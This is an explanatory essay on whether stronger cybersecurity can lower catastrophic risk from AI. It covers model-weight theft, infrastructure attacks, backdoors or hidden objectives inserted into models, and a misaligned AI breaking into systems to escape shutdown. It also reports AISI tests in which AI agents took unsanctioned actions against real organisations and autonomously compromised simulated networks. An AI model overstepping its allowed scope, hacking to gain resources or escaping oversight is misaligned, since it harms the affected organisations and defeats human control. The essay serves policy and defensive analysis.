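# Whether better cybersecurity can reduce catastrophic risk from AI if progress is not slowed

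## How hacking could contribute to an AI catastrophe

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data from people who have no right to use them, usually thieves and spies. Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring catastrophic risks now propose reducing those risks by making computers, AI laboratories and infrastructure much harder to attack. The question is whether better security can lower the chance of disaster if AI capabilities keep advancing at the present pace.

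"Catastrophe" here covers mass deaths, the lasting loss of essential services such as electricity and water, and the loss of human control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Most hacking does far less harm than any of these outcomes. In *Cybersecurity and AI* (Center for AI Safety, about early 2024), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman cites an estimate that a single attack, NotPetya, did over ten billion dollars in damage, but even that fell far short of a catastrophe in this sense.

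People who frame the question this way assume that competition will keep AI progress going. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. Many governments treat AI as a strategic asset, and they may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they doubt that other countries will do the same. Someone who thinks these pressures are too strong to overcome will look for protections that work without a slowdown. People who accept this reasoning can still favour a slowdown, and better security can also appeal to those who reject it.

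### The vocabulary of an intrusion

Suppose the staff of a company that trains AI models share files through a program bought from a software maker. The program contains a mistake that, in rare circumstances, makes it send files without checking who requested them. A mistake like this in software, hardware or a system's configuration is called a vulnerability, or flaw. An intruder finds the flaw and develops a reliable way to use it, which is called an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day because the maker does not yet know about it and so has had zero days to fix it.

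The exploit gets the intruder into one employee's account. The damage depends on access control, the rules and mechanisms that decide who or what may use a system, file or model, and for what purpose. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. If the company had followed it, the intruder could have read only files such as meeting notes. But an administrator once gave this account broad access for a project, and nobody revoked it. The intruder uses that access to copy from storage the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

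A month later the maker learns of the flaw and publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes it. The patch protects only customers who install it. Some do so the same day, some wait days, and a few have forgotten that they run the program. Meanwhile, the AI company hardens its network by removing other flaws, closing access that nobody needs, and adding barriers that an attacker must pass in turn, an approach called defence in depth. These measures help against the next intruder, but a copy of the weights has already been stolen, and whoever holds it can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

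### Four routes to catastrophe

The theft of a model matters if the model is dangerous. Some models already give expert-level help with biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Developers respond with filters and monitoring, but a thief would escape both. Like an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a stolen model could not be recalled, and its users could strip its safeguards and run it unobserved. A would-be poisoner or bioterrorist would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle those remain. RAND, a research organisation, grades developers' protection against theft on a scale of five security levels.

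Attackers could also use AI against power grids, water systems, hospitals or banks. Newman argued that such systems keep running more because the states able to attack them hold back than because they are secure, which he called a "cyberattack overhang". AI could give similar abilities to groups with less to fear from retaliation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has shrunk to days. It expects AI to shorten that time further and to raise the threat especially to poorly secured industrial equipment. Still, past attacks have had modest effects. In 2021 an extortion attack closed a major oil pipeline on the US East Coast for several days. A catastrophe would require far longer outages, or a great many at once.

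Tampering means interfering with a model during its development. An intruder or an employee might insert a backdoor, which makes the model behave in a particular way under certain conditions, or a hidden objective, which covertly steers the model wherever people use it. Because many products rely on a few models, a small group could gain a lot of secret influence this way. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to be enough to prevent it.

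Finally, the intruder might be the AI itself. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could break into systems to gain computers, money or places to run copies of itself, all of which would make it harder to shut down. The evidence for this is partial. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes no resulting harm. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents overreached while trying to complete the exercise they had been set, and none was gathering resources for an aim of its own. However, the behaviour was not limited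 to one model. In September AISI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### How well AI can hack now

Human hackers could open some of these routes without AI. AI changes how many people can try, how fast they can work and how much an attempt costs. The last route requires the AI to be able to do the hacking itself.

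Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. That conclusion was soon out of date. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a single system to retrieve hidden data. In a cyber range, it must chain many steps together across several machines in a simulated network.

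Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. A more informative test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT portion, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

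Within weeks AISI had a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These targets were easy in important ways. The models started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools. They were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

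AISI also tracks how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking, using a measure it calls a time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then calculate the task length at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

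It is hard to say how far Mythos Preview's hacking ability extends, because the test had too few long tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take people eight hours or more on every attempt, even under a deliberately low cap on how much text it could process. The human times are also uncertain, since for many tasks AISI relied on experts' estimates instead of timing people. The direction of the trend is much better supported than any particular doubling time, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

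AISI therefore built a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

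On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had completed its hardened cyber range. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents received only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

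AISI listed many caveats, the most serious of which is probably a mistake in the range's router that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could get in from outside. The range also had no security staff, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was turned off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

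The models' safeguards were also off. This matters a great deal for judging what an ordinary customer could do with the models, but hardly at all for judging what a thief could do, since someone who stole the weights would run the model in much the same condition. Some omissions also mean the results understate what the models make possible. AISI did not measure what a skilled person could achieve with the model's help, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

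An outside test by the security firm Irregular suggests that AI models may still have difficulty attacking hardened targets and avoiding detection. Irregular examined GPT-6 Astra in September and found that it consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws, but had no success against fully hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. Zero Energy did not require the ability to evade detection, because nobody was watching.

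This makes the official labels a little ambiguous. Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The model can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Anews reports that AISI's researchers said their results supported the rating for both Astra models. The results mainly concern the second condition, and "hardened" evidently meant something less demanding in AISI's range than in Irregular's toughest scenarios.

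Real networks are often easier to break into than either. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. The simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, which cites the same warning. Attackers have already used AI agents against real organisations.

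Access to these abilities is spreading in two ways. First, using the tools takes less skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes giving people eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to work on hard capture-the-flag challenges. Both novices and technically trained participants found the challenges very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them by handing them to an AI agent.

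Open-weight models also follow the leaders closely. In July 2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would also match the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh expects them to surpass it, and thinks open models will probably reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. On that schedule, preventing the theft of Astra's weights would delay the spread of its hacking skill by about a year at most.

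## The case that better security lowers the risk

People who want better security think even a year could matter. Some want to guard the strongest models, to limit dangerous abilities to a few people for as long as possible. Others expect those abilities to spread whatever anyone does, and would use the time to make everything else harder to attack. Both groups rely on much the same argument, which took more than a decade to develop.

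### From a careers post to a strategy

The *Computer Security & Cryptography* index on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long debated AI risk, lists a post by Wei Dai from about 2012 titled "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?" At the time, "friendliness" was a common word for giving an AI benign aims.

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), two staff members of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, urged people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCR) to train in security. They expected states and other well-funded attackers to target the leading AI projects. A malicious or careless thief could use the technology before its developers thought it safe. Theft could also intensify a race between projects, leaving less time for testing and for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

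Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 and had found nobody. Good candidates could earn six- or seven-figure salaries in jobs that did more for their careers. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risk needed between 3 and 15 such experts at the time and would probably need more than 25 within ten years.

Three years later Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, explained why the job would be so hard. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim on AI governance at the research group GovAI. The paper that introduced GPT-3, an early large language model, had 31 authors, and every developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The Linux kernel, one software component among many, has more than 20 million lines of code. Ladish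 and Heim thought that a developer could hold off ordinary criminals with some effort, but that states were far harder to stop. Believing that advanced AI will be strategically important is enough for a state to start stealing it, even if the belief is wrong. Some of their examples involve much less capable attackers. In 2020 hackers who were probably teenagers took over famous people's Twitter accounts by manipulating a few employees, and good security practice could have made that attack much harder.

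In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson worry about the security of computers in general, including those in AI laboratories. They say good methods exist, but trillions of dollars' worth of products already rest on insecure foundations, and nobody can rebuild all of that from scratch. They propose growing a more secure system inside the existing one until the old one becomes obsolete, roughly as personal computers began as a complement to older machines and then displaced them. People who share this view find it odd that so many stories about escaping AI have it bribe or blackmail its guards, since current software is insecure enough that an AI might escape without doing either.

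Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists security among the uses of AI that could lower the risk of catastrophe, alongside automated safety research and monitoring for new pathogens. A few months later Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that better security could lower the risk even in a world that already contains superhuman AI.

### The premises

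Put together, these writers' arguments come to something like this:

1. Several routes to an AI catastrophe pass through computers that someone has to break into.
2. People can make those computers much harder to attack.
3. They can do so without an agreement among rival companies or countries.
4. The work helps whatever kind of AI developers end up building.
5. It buys time, and people can use that time to reduce the danger further.

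Theft, attacks on infrastructure, tampering and an AI's own escape all involve getting into systems without permission. *Existential Cybersecurity Risks and AI*, a research agenda, adds that an intruder might intercept testers' messages about a critical danger they have found in a model, or that someone could alter the logs of a model in use so that nobody notices its errors. Other safety measures therefore depend on security too, because an attacker could keep their warnings from reaching the company.

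It is more doubtful that people can make computers *much* harder to attack. One method, for small, critical programs, is to prove mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. Cost has been the main obstacle. A company that builds secure software pays for all the extra work, while its customers and the public bear much of the damage from a breach. Advocates expect AI to do that work cheaply, which is plausible but would not change the incentives.

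Improving security depends less on rivals' consent than slowing AI does. Forethought points out that a group can generally speed up a helpful technology on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one is more likely to need consensus. A laboratory can fix vulnerabilities in its network even if its competitors don't fix theirs. This is probably the proposal's main attraction for anyone who has given up on slowing AI.

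Security work also depends less than most safety research on guesses about future AI. A barrier that stops intruders from reading a file works whether the intruder is a person, a language model or an AI design nobody has thought of yet.

Forethought argues that a small speed-up can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Suppose that in ten months criminals will be able to use AI to find flaws in hospital software, and that the software's makers will be able to do so in twelve. Speeding up the makers by three months would put them a month ahead. Researchers could do this by, for example, collecting training data for defensive tools or persuading AI companies to devote more computing power to them. Forethought thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on accelerating helpful AI applications of all kinds.

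Forethought expects outside effort to bring forward tools that the market already wants by perhaps only weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. Cybersecurity is a large industry with paying customers, so outside effort would probably help most where nobody is paying, as with old hospital equipment or free software that volunteers maintain. People also have to use the extra time well. If a developer uses it only to train a stronger model, everyone else will be no better prepared for the next danger.

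### Guarding the models

The five premises support two quite different programmes. One is to guard the models by keeping the weights from thieves and, in stricter forms, by limiting who may use or build powerful models at all. Zabel and Muehlhauser were mainly concerned with theft, as were Ladish and Heim. Forethought adds that if few developers have powerful models, they may find it easier to agree not to race, and that strong security makes it harder for a rogue model to copy itself out of the laboratory. Only a handful of leading developers need protecting, compared with the millions of organisations that run vulnerable software.

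Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that restricting access is the wrong priority. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will spread slowly through the economy. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies such as export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to train a capable model is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would have to impose ever harsher controls to get the same result. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in it affects them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft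 Windows.

Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), answers the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where controls took decades of diplomacy and worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that restrictions can gain a few months at most. They also note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and much of digital security.

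AISI's measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking roughly support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months. But defenders can do useful work in that time. Project Glasswing gave some of them a head start, which they could have lost immediately if someone had stolen the model. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and accept that limiting access might help in the short run.

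The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's whole case against nonproliferation and still want AI companies to have excellent security. A company can stop spies from copying its weights without asking for a licensing regime or a ban on anyone else's models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list the theft of weights among the shocks society should prepare for.

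### Protecting everything else

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They start from a weakness in the safeguards that developers build into models. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious link. That information is in the attacker's other software. They therefore argue that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access. To defend against biological attacks, they would rely on screening orders for dangerous materials. They recommend the same approach to misaligned AI, a risk they consider speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

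Kapoor and Narayanan also think defenders can gain more from AI than attackers. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could for a time take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

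People who would rather guard the models can object that building resilience takes too long. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and protecting them requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, at which the US federal government has a poor record. Many people at home would have to act, though the work needs no treaty with China. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions only postpone the need for resilience. If a technical breakthrough makes powerful models cheap to train, a country that relied on restrictions will suffer more because it did not prepare.

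A harder objection is that resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term, includes giving defenders wide access to powerful AI, partly through open-weight models. That could be disastrous if someone builds an AI that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and sort resilience measures into four groups. They argue that three of them, which include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and research funding, will help however AI develops. The other, which includes open model releases and competition among regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would come too late for models already released.

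### Defence against a superhuman AI

Buterin (2025) does not assume that AI will stay normal. *My response to AI 2027* addresses a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has supposedly cured cancer by then.

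Buterin begins with disease. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, within Buterin's own range of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. That is true only near the top of the range, because each person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut would leave the disease spreading. But his argument does not depend on a perfect defence, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose.

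All this depends on cybersecurity good enough to stop the hostile AI from switching the defences off. Buterin's argument also requires that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, and that the AI does not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defenders heavily in the end, though many security professionals think defenders can never do much better than fix flaws quickly as they turn up. An AI that finds flaws is very dangerous while only attackers have it. Once developers have it too, they can run it on every change and fix what it finds before release, so an attacker who runs the same tool on the finished product finds little. Buterin expects flaws to persist where people struggle to specify what they want from the software, and in programs that matter too little for anyone to perfect. He argues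 that neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. That seems too quick, because setting up a hospital's network involves thousands of decisions about who may see or change what, and people often get them wrong.

His evidence is thin as well. He cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took it from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile, and it assumes that developers use the best security techniques. He puts more weight on challenging the premises of *AI 2027*, in which a hundred million superintelligent AI copies think 2,400 times as fast as people. If they cannot write code without such bugs, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes.

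That is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible in principle, but it does not show that anyone will install the software in time or that the AI writing it will be trustworthy. One critic of the essay noted that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied, so they could withhold the crucial defences or build them badly.

Buterin largely accepts the condition behind this objection, because he considers defence unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, which puts him at odds with those who would confine the strongest models to a few trusted developers. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He also thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty, and he does not offer defence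 as a substitute for slowing down. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to delay superintelligence.

### Suppose security were solved

Most of these arguments mix uncertainty about how secure computers can become with uncertainty about how much that would help. Darmani, a LessWrong user with a doctorate in an area of computer science outside AI, tried to separate the two in a question posted on 12 June 2022, "How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?" Darmani asked readers how much the risk from AI would fall if important applications had almost no flaws and most old software, including the programs inside everyday devices, were similarly secure.

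Several people answered that the risk would hardly fall, mainly because an AI could manipulate people instead. The most favourable answer started from the uneven abilities of AI systems. An AI might surpass people at language and code but still be poor at robotics. It would presumably be superhuman at hacking, and secure computers would take that advantage away. It could try to become stronger in the physical world, but that would take time. AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself board games, improved very fast because it could practise in a perfect simulation of the game. No such simulation exists for the physical world, so the AI would have to run real experiments, with the equipment and delays they involve.

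The part of this picture about hacking has held up well, judging by results on AISI's hardened range. The assumption that hacking is such AI's *main* advantage is weaker, because an AI that is superhuman at language may also be very good at persuasion.

Another argument on the forum was that an AI no cleverer than people could steal computing power, as criminals already do when they break into computers to mine cryptocurrency. In some cases the extra power could turn a system that its developers could manage into one they could not. Better security would matter a great deal here, because the attacker would have only roughly human ability.

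One respondent thought that security helps only by gaining time for something else, and described two situations where that time would be valuable. In one, the leading laboratory gets close to a dangerous threshold and pauses to work on alignment, but someone steals its code and launches the unfinished system. In the other, a prototype less capable than a person escapes from a test before its developers discover that it is misaligned. If it had stayed contained, they would have found the problem and could have stopped.

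The same respondent did not think the whole internet could be secured against a superintelligence, and would focus on protecting laboratories' code from human thieves and building test environments that give a model few ways to escape. AISI's own runs with open internet access showed that test environments still need work. The respondent thought outsiders could do little to improve them because each company builds its own test systems and keeps them private.

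## The case that attackers gain as much as defenders

Attackers can use the same AI that much of the case for better security relies on to do defensive work cheaply. A model that finds a flaw for a program's owner finds it just as readily for an attacker, and the attacker has less left to do. The owner must write a patch, test it and get every customer to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit and one customer who hasn't installed the patch.

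Money spent on AI security tools may do less good than it seems. Suppose a foundation pays for a better flaw-finding model, and criminals get a similar one a few months later. Both sides can now find flaws at a tenth of the old cost. The offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend relative to a defender to reach a given chance of success, may not have changed. If defenders are slower than attackers to act on the flaws they find, the balance has moved against them. And if the foundation's work helped the criminals build their model, it has made things worse.

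*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most thorough attempt to work out which side gains. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each. He relied on a literature review and structured brainstorming, and calls the results preliminary. He also thought the AI of early 2025 was too error-prone to work alone. That view is now out of date, at least for attack, as tests on AISI's hardened range showed.

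### What favours the attacker

Attackers can fail many times and need to succeed only once. AI strengthens this advantage by reducing the resources each attempt takes. If attackers try ten times as often, a defender must make each attempt about a tenth as likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins steady. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that criminals can therefore profit from AI agents that usually fail. However, Lohn points out that each attempt may expose the attacker's tools and servers, so more attempts give defenders more to trace.

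How much a single success matters depends on how many flaws there are to find. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weak attacking AI that finds a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker gets in as long as the defender missed one of the thousand. Even if a defender finds 90% of a program's flaws, an attacker who finds ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. But if the stronger model finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no unfixed flaw to use. Buterin's optimism about defence requires something close to this.

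Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that complex software contains so many flaws that better tools will keep finding more for the foreseeable future. Withers also argues that older security software cost almost nothing to run, so defenders could use it everywhere. The best AI models are expensive to run and do better the longer they run. A company may not be able to afford to check all its systems with the best model, while an attacker with the same budget can focus on one part of the network.

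That is a serious problem for a company protecting its own unusual systems. It matters less for widely used software, where the maker can pay for one search and send the fix to millions of customers. By Withers's figures, the price of any given level of AI ability has also fallen at least tenfold a year, so the cost argument applies mainly to attackers who can afford the newest models.

Attackers also pick their targets, and AI could let them tailor attacks to less valuable ones. Zhuo and colleagues explain that a tailored attack took so much expert labour that attackers saved it for valuable victims and used crude automated tools on everyone else. Judging by the low cost of the runs on AISI's hardened range, an AI agent could cheaply tailor an attack on a small clinic. Lohn doubts that AI adds much to the advantage of choosing targets, since simple scans already find vulnerable machines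 all over the internet, but finding a weak target was never the main expense.

Timing matters most just after someone publishes a flaw. In October 2026 security firms disclosed critical flaws they had used AI to find in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that hacking attempts then surged into the millions, though it is unclear whether the attackers used AI. Lohn thinks that speed could help defenders more than attackers in this situation, because attackers are already fast. Defenders do have more room to improve, but much of their delay comes from testing and installing patches, and they have to trust an AI before they let it do either.

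Defenders have good reason to be careful with updates, because they must keep their services running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. An attacker whose tool crashes half its targets can move on to the rest. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI's occasional errors also hurt defenders more, because an attacker can rerun a failed attempt, while a single missed intrusion can defeat a whole defence. AI could reduce the attacker's advantage by testing updates against a company's own mix of systems, which Lohn considers a bigger opportunity than writing patches faster.

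A little evidence suggests that AI defenders can keep up with AI attackers. In contests where AI agents attacked and defended machines and lost points for downtime, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between how often attackers got in and how often defenders succeeded without breaking the service. The result may not apply to companies that run old systems.

### What favours the defender

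An attacker usually has to get past several barriers, such as firewalls and antivirus software, and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. AI could let a small organisation run and watch more barriers than its staff could manage, but it could also let attackers get through each one faster. Lohn notes that defenders control some of the pace, since they can require human approval before anyone deletes important files or encrypts a disk. Even a cleverer attacker has to wait for that approval. Some flaws let attackers bypass the barriers altogether. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let outsiders read other people's private information directly from websites' servers.

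Each step also gives the defender a chance to notice the intruder, and AI should make this much easier. Companies collect more alerts than their analysts can read, and they discard potentially useful data. A model could go through far more of it, at any hour. AI attackers are also fairly easy to notice at present, as Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra suggested. Horizon3, a security firm, tested 21 models and found that they fell for decoys, such as fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times. Developers could probably train models to fall for decoys much less often.

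In the longer run, AI may make intruders harder to detect. Human hackers usually steer an intrusion from outside, and the traffic can reveal them, as it did after Russian hackers compromised the software maker SolarWinds. Withers expects an agent that makes its own decisions to need much less of this traffic. But an attacker must either use a model small enough to hide on the victim's machines or send data out to a larger one, and both can alert the defender. Defenders can run the largest model they can afford on all their data. This seems likely to be one of their more durable advantages, at least until small models become much better.

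Defenders also have the advantage of deciding which machines connect to each other, who may log in and whether a system goes online at all. Many use this advantage badly. The US government's guidance on securing information systems is almost 500 pages long. Rob Joyce, who led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, said his team took the time to know a network better than its designers did.

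AI could strengthen this advantage more than any other, because much of the work is tedious but not especially difficult. If expert-level AI became widely available, Lohn suggests, a small company could set up its network as well as a large one and might be harder to attack, since it has less to defend. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that poorly funded organisations, and countries that lose access to the best models, may face stronger attackers without getting stronger defences. AI also makes systems harder to defend in some ways. It produces more code to protect, companies build it into products even though attackers can trick it, and it may replace the manual controls that staff would need after an attack.

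### Permission to use the tools

Even defenders who have a good AI tool may not be free to use it, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An exploit either works or fails, which gives an AI a clear signal to act on. Defence often provides no such signal, and a defender's mistakes affect live systems. A bad firewall rule can stop a business just as an intruder can, so a human has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, and says organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defence.

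Bengio and colleagues add that AI security tools have no standard method of quality assurance. That makes it hard for a hospital or a power company to adopt them, whereas a criminal can try an unreliable tool the day it appears. Buying also takes time, so a purchasing department may approve one model when attackers are already using its successor. Lohn suggests approving a whole product line in advance, so that new versions arrive automatically. That would save months, but the organisation would be trusting models it had not checked. Government hackers face some constraints too, because they answer to superiors who worry about retaliation.

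Research meant for defenders can also equip attackers. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to predict attacks by training AI agents to hack. They would confine these agents to monitored test networks and use the findings to train separate agents that only defend. Yet they also argue that restricting access to AI models fails because models leak and other people rebuild them, and this applies equally to their hacking agents. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that researchers who build such agents often say their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use. Even if that is true now, it will not be true for long if models keep improving.

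Much security work avoids this problem. Lohn thinks it is easy to exaggerate how alike attack and defence are. Finding flaws helps both, but an attacker gains nothing when a company requires a second proof of identity at login, limits who can open a file or rewrites old code in a safer language. The objection is therefore strongest against paying for better flaw-finding models and much weaker against paying for routine measures like these.

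### One balance or many

Some scholars think it is a mistake to ask which side has the advantage in general. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) that a balance between attack and defence exists only for a particular operation, with a particular goal, between particular adversaries. She would compare the net benefit of attacking with the net benefit of defending. She thinks attackers seem to have the advantage mostly because their goals are simpler and organisations manage their defences badly.

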